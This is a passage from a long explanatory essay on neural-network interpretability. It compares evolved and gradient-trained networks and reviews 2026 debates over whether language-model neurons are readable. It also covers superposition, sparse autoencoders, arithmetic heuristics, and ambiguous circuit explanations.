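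*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) kept the butterfly network's layers but changed its training objective. A second network compressed each neuron's picture into two numbers and then reconstructed it. The first network had to draw the butterfly while keeping the reconstruction error low, which penalised irregular neurons. In successful runs, its neurons were more symmetrical and often showed recognisable features of the butterfly. However, some random starting weights gave worse results, and the butterfly's small body came out less accurately.

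The pictures are neat partly because the penalty rewards neatness, so the researchers also tested a similar penalty on arithmetic. They trained a small language-model-style network on half of the division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Such networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve the rest. With a common penalty on large weights, the typical network needed 98,000 steps to solve at least 99 per cent of the unseen problems, and the best version of the new penalty reduced this to 8,000. Regularity inside a network can therefore accompany a gain in performance. However, some versions in which the second network kept its random starting weights also helped, so part of the gain may come simply from restricting what the first network can do.

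### How widely information spreads

Hintze and Adami compared evolution and gradient descent on a task that involved no human selection. A recurrent network was briefly shown a block that was large or small, bright or dark, and on the left or right, and had to identify which of the eight combinations it was. They evolved 50 networks and trained 50 others by gradient descent until all 100 performed the task perfectly.

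They then measured how much the state of one group of neurons helped to predict the next state of another, beyond what the second group's own state already predicted. An earlier study of single pairs of neurons had found that the training method made no difference to how information flow related to the weights. But studying pairs can miss information that neurons carry jointly. If a neuron computes XOR, for example, neither input alone helps to predict its output, but the two together determine it. Hintze and Adami looked at larger groups and found that information flowed through smaller sets of neurons in the evolved networks, although the overall distribution of weights was much the same. The evolved networks also withstood changes to their weights better.

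This is some evidence that the search method matters. But the scoring also differed, because gradient descent reduced the squared error, while evolution also rewarded the number of correct answers. The robustness may also come from mutation, because a network whose offspring fail after small changes leaves few descendants. If so, adding random noise to the weights during gradient descent might have a similar effect. A network in which information flows through a few neurons isn't necessarily modular, since the same few could carry everything.

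*Influence of the learning method in the performance of feedforward neural networks* (2014) also found that evolved networks were more robust. Networks trained with a genetic algorithm tolerated having hidden neurons switched off two at a time far better than those trained by gradient descent. The evolved networks may have concentrated their computation in a few neurons, or they may have spread it across spare copies.

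The kind of network can matter even when evolution produces all of them. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, evolved agents to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Some agents had ordinary recurrent networks, some had LSTMs (a more elaborate recurrent design), and some had Markov Brains (networks of logic gates). Each had ten memory units or comparable memory. They measured how much information each unit held about a block's size, position and direction beyond what the agent's sensors currently showed.

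They also measured how much these records overlapped. Each pair of features in a unit overlaps by the smaller of its two amounts, and the unit's score is the sum over all pairs. A unit that holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about position and 0.3 about size therefore scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7, while a unit that records only one feature scores 0. Among agents that performed perfectly, the Markov Brains kept information in a few places, while the other two kinds spread it across their memory. But localised information doesn't make a network easy to understand. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) describes both evolved neural networks and Markov networks as difficult to understand, though researchers can reduce some Markov networks to a set of logical rules.

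Designers can also force information into a few places. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares an ordinary trained network, whose information was spread over many neurons, with a composite network whose information had to pass through two. In the composite network, the amount of information neurons relayed accounted for at least 75 per cent of the variation in the damage caused by removing them, compared with as little as 45 per cent in the ordinary network.

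### Fitting without simple rules

Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argue in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020) that evolution and neural network training both adjust a huge number of parameters to fit a huge number of cases, and that neither requires discovering the simple rule behind those cases. With enough examples, a system can handle a new case by interpolating between similar ones.

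For example, a system could approximate x² between 0 and 1 by drawing straight lines between points on the curve spaced 0.1 apart in x. At x = 0.55 it would give 0.305, close to the true value of 0.3025. But if the last line continued to x = 3, the system would give 4.8 instead of 9. Anyone who inspected the system would find only a list of short lines, not the rule "multiply x by itself".

On this view, people should expect to understand what such a system was fitted to and how, but not to find simple rules inside it. The trained skull, for example, matches every pixel without using the skull's symmetry. The evolved skull fits equally well and does use the symmetry, so dense data makes simple rules unnecessary but doesn't prevent them.

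### Leftovers from earlier stages

The AI researcher Naomi Saphra draws a different lesson from evolution in the essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). Biologists don't assume that every part of an animal has a use today. A whale has small hip bones because its ancestors walked on land. Saphra argues that a trained network may contain similar leftovers, so researchers who study only the finished network may invent a purpose for a part that no longer has one.

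Ranadive and colleagues (2023) found a likely case in networks that classify photographs. Neurons that respond mainly to one class of object appear in the first few passes through the training data, when the network depends on them, and many later fade. Suppressing this specialisation early harms training, but doing so later has little effect on final accuracy. A researcher might therefore label one of the remaining neurons accurately and still misjudge its importance.

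Leftovers from earlier stages may be easier to deal with in networks than in organisms, because researchers can save a network at every stage of training, whereas the fossil record has gaps. Training can also remove old parts. Kumar and colleagues cite work suggesting that some networks go through a "cleanup" stage, in which a general method replaces earlier memorised answers. But history can also create order, as in the evolved skull, which is orderly because its ancestors became symmetrical first.

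### The search or its conditions

The evidence so far suggests that the conditions of a search matter more than whether it is evolution or gradient descent. Four comparisons bear on this most directly:

| Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| type of evolutionary algorithm | people choosing freely, or a fixed target picture | larger networks with the fixed target |
| gradient descent and the butterfly | no extra penalty, or a penalty on irregular neurons | more regular neurons with the penalty, in some runs |
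| evolution and the falling-block task | logic gates, or recurrent networks | more localised information with logic gates |
| recurrent network and block-naming task | evolution, or gradient descent | more focused information flow with evolution |

In the first three comparisons, the search method stayed the same and the result still changed. The same happened in earlier simulations, where evolution produced modules with a connection cost and tangled designs without one. The last comparison is an exception, and it comes closest to changing only the search method. The four studies also measured different things, so nobody can yet say how large the effect of the search method is compared with that of its conditions. "Evolution" also covers very different procedures. Genetic algorithms behave completely differently from evolution strategies, another family of evolutionary methods, according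 to the LessWrong discussion *selection for selectability inductive biases in evolution*.

A better test would be to train a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors in order, from the first symmetrical blobs to the finished skull, and then sweep its weights. If the order of discovery explains why the evolved network is tidy, the trained one should become tidier too. If it stays just as fractured, the search method or the human selection probably matters more.

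Some alignment researchers hope to replace such comparisons with general results, which Wentworth calls selection theorems. A selection theorem for modularity would state which pressures produce modules in any optimised system. The two-weight model of changing goals is a small example. It requires only that the weights move in the direction that improves performance, so it applies to both gradient descent and evolution.

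Finding the right conditions has proved difficult. In 2022 a group working on this programme tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's experiment with neural networks and alternating goals. The networks didn't become modular across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and ways of choosing parents. The attempt wasn't an exact replication and didn't include the experiment with logic circuits. One possible explanation is that switching repeatedly between the same two goals favours networks tuned to that particular switch, which need not be modular. The group proposed using many goals that share the same subtasks and never showing a network the same goal twice, so that it couldn't become tuned to any particular change.

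## Whether single neurons in language models have a readable meaning

A network that doesn't divide into large modules could still be readable if each of its neurons did one thing that people could name. For several years most researchers thought this was hopeless for language models, because so many neurons each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic reported that the neurons are much easier to read than most had thought, though other researchers dispute how strongly their numbers support this.

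A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Both read from the residual stream, a running list of several thousand numbers for each token, and add their results to it. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP layers. Each neuron calculates a single number, its activation, from the stream, then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the stream. Interpreting a neuron therefore involves working out both what activates it and what it adds.

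### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and web browsers' requests to websites. The best-known example, from the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that the two share no underlying feature and the neuron happened to learn both.

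Attempts to label neurons in bulk had poor results. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, then tested how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues rated how interpretable the neurons of a one-layer language model were, on a scale from 0 to 14 (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

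A neuron can become polysemantic in two different ways. In the earlier mixed design for carrying x and y, each channel responds to both numbers, but there are as many channels as numbers, and a rotation separates them perfectly. The superposition hypothesis describes a harder case, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so no rotation could give each feature its own neuron.

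### Two features in one number

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to check completely. Each network had to compress a list of features, x, into a shorter list, h, and then rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In the training data, each feature had a certain chance of being 0, meaning absent, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1.

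The smallest case has two features and one number, h, to store them in. If the weights are +1 and −1 and the constants are 0, then h is x₁ − x₂. The network rebuilds the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Rebuilt x₁ | Rebuilt x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The network rebuilds either feature perfectly when it is active alone, but when both are active they partly cancel and both outputs are wrong. Without the ReLU, the network would rebuild x₂ as −0.8 in the first row, so sharing would fail even with one active feature.

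Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. The alternative is to use h for x₁ alone and lose x₂. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. Losing x₂ gives an average squared error of p/3, because the average square of x₂ when it is active is 1/3. Sharing causes no error unless both features are active, which has probability p². The average squared error in that case is also 1/3, so the total is p²/3.

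If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, sharing reduces the error a hundredfold. If each is active more than about 57 per cent of the time, dropping x₂ and always guessing its average value gives a smaller error.

Most of what a language model must recognise is rare. A particular village or chess opening is absent from nearly every token, so two such features could share a number and almost never be present at the same time. Elhage and colleagues saw the predicted change in their experiments. When features were common, the network stored only the most important ones. As features became rarer, it stored more of them by letting them overlap, at first in opposite pairs like the one above. In a space with many dimensions, a network can also give features directions almost at right angles to each other, so each interferes slightly with many others.

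Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron, though they thought it very unclear how far their toy-model results would generalise. If so, a network could overlap its features in many ways that work almost equally well, and we could learn nothing about two features from the fact that they share a neuron.

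### Separating the features with a second network

Sparse autoencoders are designed to undo the sharing. The first half of a sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activity, perhaps 4,000 numbers, into a much longer list of feature strengths, perhaps 32,000, nearly all of them zero. The second half gives each feature a direction, multiplies it by the feature's strength, and adds up the results to rebuild the original activity. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to one thing people can name.

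The method often produces readable features. Bricken and colleagues extracted many from their one-layer model. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports features for curves that no single neuron in that model seemed to detect, which filled gaps in the known set of curve detectors. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

But a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activity it rebuilds. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activity, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The activity that the autoencoder misses still affects the model's answers, but nobody can read it.

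The features can also be misleading. In a larger dictionary, one general feature may split into several narrow ones. A narrow feature may also replace a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead, so someone who trusted the first feature's label would make a wrong prediction. Researchers who want to detect or change something in a model often get better results from simpler methods trained on labelled examples.

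### Circuits made of neurons

These problems matter more if the original neurons would do just as well, but few researchers had checked this properly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, made the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons.

Their main task was grammatical agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs, and kept the neurons that contributed most as the circuit. To test the circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with its average, which should leave the gap intact. They also did the same to the circuit, which should destroy the gap. A circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, which made it about as small as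 circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the output of the whole MLP layer, which adds together the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times larger. The difference makes sense because those outputs are linear sums that could be rotated like the channels for x and y, while each hidden neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap with a better way of estimating each neuron's contribution.

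Arora and colleagues then asked an instruction-trained version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons with a strong influence on the answer. To interpret these neurons, they used descriptions that a language model had written in an earlier project, which generated 20 candidates per neuron and kept the one from which another model could best predict the neuron's activity. They picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the strength of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

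However, a small circuit shows only that few neurons matter for a task, and each of the 200 agreement neurons might still do a dozen unrelated things elsewhere. The 23 neurons in the Texas circuit are also a favourable sample, because the researchers chose them for their clear descriptions. Arora and colleagues add that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

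### Cats, cars and V shapes

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have a readable meaning and that researchers had misread the classic evidence against it. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped produce much of that evidence. He helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field and started OpenAI's 2023 labelling project.

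DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) describes his new account of the cat-and-car neuron. He looked again at the images that activated it and at its connections to other neurons, and concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that widens outwards. The faces of foxes and some rising flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, round shapes suppress it. On this account, the neuron detects a single feature, and it looked polysemantic because people sort pictures by object rather than shape.

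The circuit that introduced the idea of superposition contained a car detector that appeared to spread its signal over several dog detectors in the next layer. Cammarata and his colleagues had thought that the network stored the car signal in the dog detectors so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog detectors, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

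He also retrained InceptionV1. With the original design, the late layers were still messy, though the least readable neurons he followed during training seemed to come to respond to related things rather than arbitrary ones. With a modern design of about the same size and the same training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Networks of this kind stayed broadly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

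In another test, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again. If a lack of space makes networks pack unrelated features together, each of the ten neurons should have responded to several unrelated features. Instead, according to DeepTech深科技, neurons that detected broader features, such as any continuous curve or closed loop, replaced those that had detected curves at particular angles. This is good evidence about curves, which are common in photographs. But the toy model predicts that networks will drop or merge common features before they make them share space, so the test is less informative about the rare facts that a language model has to store.

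Some evidence from image networks still favours combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image network, the main directions of variation in the neurons' joint activity gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like InceptionV1, is an old design. It is harder for him to explain the extra curve detectors that sparse autoencoders found by blaming the old design, because they were in InceptionV1's early layers and he blames the design mainly for problems in the late layers.

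### What the 90 per cent counts

From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, called the gate and the up value, and combines them as

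activation = gate / (1 + e^(−gate)) × up

If the gate is 3, an up value of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an up value of −2 gives about −5.7. If the gate is −3, the activation is near zero for either up value. The gate therefore mostly determines whether the neuron acts, and the up value determines the sign. The neuron adds its fixed list of numbers when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative, so positive and negative activations can serve different functions.

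Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. A neuron that detects Korean text at one pole and citations at the other would count as two clean poles. The single number in the toy model, which is the simplest possible case of superposition, would too, because a positive value always means the first feature and a negative value always means the second. The 90 per cent is therefore compatible with two unrelated features sharing a neuron, but it is evidence against the larger, arbitrary mixtures that would make neurons hard to read.

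The figure also depends on the threshold below which the auditor ignores activations. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. When he considered only strong activations, in small samples, about 97 per cent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

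It is also unclear what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that most of the remaining cases come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows new branches during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who didn't know this history might count three jobs instead of one with branches. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and treats it as a rough guide. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't measure progress since 2023, because the models, tools and standards all changed.

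People can find a connection between almost any two things if they are ingenious enough, so a description should also have to predict new cases. In a test of 200 randomly chosen neurons, AI agents used each description to write new texts that should activate the neuron and texts with a similar meaning that should not. For the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76 per cent of the texts that should activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11 per cent of those that should not. This is better evidence than the 90 per cent, because a vague description would have failed on the texts with a similar meaning. The results also show that many descriptions are incomplete or slightly wrong.

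*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) includes several sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, since a person could label most of a model's neurons and still be unable to explain most of what the model does with them. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far.

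### Strong activations and machine-written descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons between them. They kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

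This means that the weak activations, which are the hardest to describe, contribute little to the average prediction. The model may still need the other 92 per cent of its neurons, because a different 320 may be the strongest for each token. If all tokens were equally hard to predict, a 58 per cent rise on one token in twenty and no change on the rest would also average 2.9 per cent. A rare skill that relied on many weak activations could therefore suffer badly with little effect on the average.

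Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by looking at which earlier neurons made it fire and which later ones used its output, then grouping similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. This way of counting is less subjective than asking whether two texts seem related, because it depends partly on what the network does with the neuron.

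AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description and a passage of text, a separate judge model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire. But the passages that made the neuron fire were compared with random text, which makes the task easy. For a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, the vaguer description "ships" would be enough to distinguish passages about the *Titanic* from recipes and football reports.

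The figure would also be less impressive in ordinary use, where most neurons rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires but wrongly flag 4,995 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags would be correct.

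The researchers also tested whether a description could replace the neuron. They switched the neuron off, had a model estimate from the description how active it would have been at each token, and substituted the estimates. For strong activations, the estimates repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could repair. This test is harder than recognising passages because the estimates must be roughly right in strength as well as timing, but it leaves out weak activations.

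Some texts that the agents wrote from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions must have captured something that the neurons respond to. But these results don't rule out a second, unrelated trigger that nobody thought to try.

### What a neuron adds to the model

All these descriptions focus on what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it contributes "John" to the output. The machine-written description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

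Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron adds using the J-lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle of a model into the words that activity makes more likely. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to a different layer, which makes neurons easier to compare across a model.

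The 1 per cent figure covers only what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so a neuron that added one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole would not count as an exception. It doesn't measure whether people can predict when the neuron will fire. The result depends on the J-lens, which may miss contributions that don't correspond to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy data corrupts some of the J-lens's readings, and they have developed a version that reveals the steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

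Single facts were still spread across neurons, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. This differs from superposition as Elhage and colleagues described it, where features that share a neuron can be completely unrelated.

Neurons also proved useful without extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their labels, which describe what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. A neuron with a wrong label would be unlikely to do either job well, so these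 results are some independent evidence that the labels are informative.

### More neurons in larger models

The figure of 92.2 per cent comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, the researchers measured how many neurons they had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply:

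| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Nobody can follow 286,000 neurons by eye, even if each has a perfect label. Arora and colleagues needed far fewer, about 200, because they asked only how the model chooses between two forms of a verb. The larger numbers are for everything that goes into predicting a token.

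The rise may partly reflect a stricter test for larger models. They usually have a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of it is a smaller amount. In every family, the number of neurons needed also grew more slowly than the number of parameters. A neuron needed for many tokens can still have only one function, so these results don't contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent. inneratom-ai plan to test that figure separately by labelling neurons.

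Their results do weaken the headline figure of 92.2 per cent for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. That figure leaves out the shared expert, which processes every token and which the study left intact. If the shared expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them.

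inneratom-ai also suspects that mixture-of-experts models make neurons look more selective than they are. If the router sends an expert mostly computer code, the expert's neurons will seem to specialise in code, regardless of how they would respond to other text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. The result may not carry over to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where inneratom-ai hasn't run this check and the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

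The choice of text could also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that safety researchers mainly want to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and suggests testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around its safety training. A neuron's description might fail on text unlike any that the agents examined, just as Robby's wall-following made sense on the original board but failed when extra walls appeared.

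### Where features may still overlap

Readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors argues that something like superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that use most of their capacity.

The sizes of the residual stream and the neuron layers make this plausible. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and about 459,000 neurons across all the layers add to it. That is 112 neurons for every number, so their contributions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Because there are so many neurons, features have less need to share them. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. As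 further evidence, she cites a method for splitting a model's weights into simpler working parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons.

If she is right, the unit researchers should study depends on the part of the model. They could sensibly start with single neurons in the MLP layers, but the residual stream would still require sparse autoencoders or subspaces like those that separated grammar from meaning. Nobody has yet settled the question by direct measurement. Researchers could test it with rare facts that never occur together, for which sharing neurons should be most useful, by checking whether the same neurons store unrelated facts more often than chance would predict.

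## Why readable parts may not explain the whole system

Researchers could label every neuron in a language model correctly and still be unable to explain the model. It may have too many parts for anyone to keep track of. When researchers remove a part, other parts may compensate, making it hard to tell what the removed part did. Several explanations may fit the same network equally well. Finding the smallest set of parts that can perform a task may take an impractical amount of computation.

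### Subtraction by rough rules

Children learn to subtract column by column, a procedure that works for numbers of any length. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in four language models and found a large collection of rough rules instead.

The researchers gave the models problems such as 226 − 68. To find which components mattered, they ran a second problem, such as 21 + 17, copied one component's activity from that run into the first, and measured how far the model's answer moved from 158 towards 38. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator together at the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough to get the answers right.

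Most of these neurons follow a rule that people can state. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the model's score for the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, for example. No single rule gives the answer, but their effects add up. The table illustrates this for 226 − 68, using the range rule from the study and three invented rules. Each rule adds one point to the answers it favours:

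| Rule | 148 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| result between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| result is even | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| result leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The right answer, 158, is the only number that gets all four points.

For each of the four arithmetic operations, Nikankin and colleagues took the 3,200 most important neurons and sorted 91 per cent of them into types of rule. They then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a given problem brought accuracy close to zero.

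In short, these models do arithmetic by adding up many rough clues. That summary correctly predicts which problems will lose the most accuracy when someone removes a rule, but not which problems the model gets wrong. In Llama 3 8B, the problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than the ones it got right. The two groups did differ in how strongly the neurons together supported the right answer, but only slightly. To predict a particular mistake, someone would have to add up the contributions of a great many neurons, which a computer can do but a person can't by eye.

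Other models may work differently. These four process a multi-digit number as a single token, whereas column subtraction needs separate digits. Small networks trained only on addition with wrap-around have learned compact procedures, so gradient descent doesn't always produce a collection of rules.

### When other parts take over

Removing one type of rule did limited damage because the remaining rules already favoured the right answer. In other cases, the remaining parts change what they do. McGrath and colleagues (2023) switched off single attention layers in a language model and found that another layer compensated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false discoveries in the field, cites this "hydra effect" as one reason switching off a component may leave behaviour unchanged.

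Suppose part A adds 5 points to the score of the right answer and part B adds 1. When A is switched off, B's contribution rises to 4, so the total falls from 6 to 4. Switching off only B lowers the total to 5. These two tests suggest that A contributes 2 points and B contributes 1, but switching off both lowers the total by 6.

Organisms can compensate for deleted genes too. Rossi and colleagues (2015) studied the zebrafish gene *egfl7*, which helps build blood vessels. Fish had severe defects when the researchers blocked production of the gene's protein, but fish with a disabling mutation in the gene looked normal. Other genes were more active in the mutants, and some of these genes could repair the defects in the first group. A biologist who had seen only the mutants might have concluded that *egfl7* does very little.

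On Woodward's account of explanation, each of these experiments correctly answers one what-if question, about what happens if a part is missing. It is a mistake to treat that answer as a measure of what the part does in the intact system. In a neural network, researchers can reduce the risk of this mistake by recording every later layer before and after an ablation to see which ones changed.

Researchers can also check a group of neurons for backups by removing them in combination. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that this is practical if the group is small. Ten neurons give 1,023 combinations, but thirty give more than a billion. A researcher can therefore test a few neurons already suspected of backing one another up, but not every combination in a whole model.

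### Five explanations of six units

A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how several explanations can fit one system. It has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and six units:

| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| A | y |
| B and C | x |
| D and E | 1 if x and y differ, otherwise 0 |
| F | always 0 |

The output is 1 if an odd number of units are 1. B and C cancel out, as do D and E, so the output always equals y.

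Unit A gives the right output by itself if we switch off all the others. B and D also give it together, because B supplies x and D supplies whether y differs from x. Replacing B with C, D with E, or both gives three more pairs that work. That makes five circuits, each of which fails if any of its units is removed. They describe two methods, because A copies y, while the pairs work it out from x and whether y differs from x.

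Trained networks can be just as ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched toy models exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Many remained even when they kept only circuits that were both accurate and minimal. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore doesn't always leave only one, although in the six-unit network it would leave only A.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network and scoring it by its average error on a stated set of what-if questions. This is close to Woodward's account, except that the questions are written down in advance. If several explanations tie, researchers should report all of them or ask more varied questions. Asking fewer questions would only make it easier for an explanation to fit.

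In the six-unit network, none of the five circuits correctly predicts what happens when any one unit is removed from the whole network. If A were the full explanation, removing B would do no harm, but without B the output is wrong whenever x is 1. The circuit made of B and D fails because it implies that removing A would do no harm, when in fact the output is then always 0. Only an explanation that includes all five units from A to E predicts every removal correctly. Testing removals eliminates the ambiguity here, but the explanation grows from one unit to five.

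### A dead salmon and an untrained model

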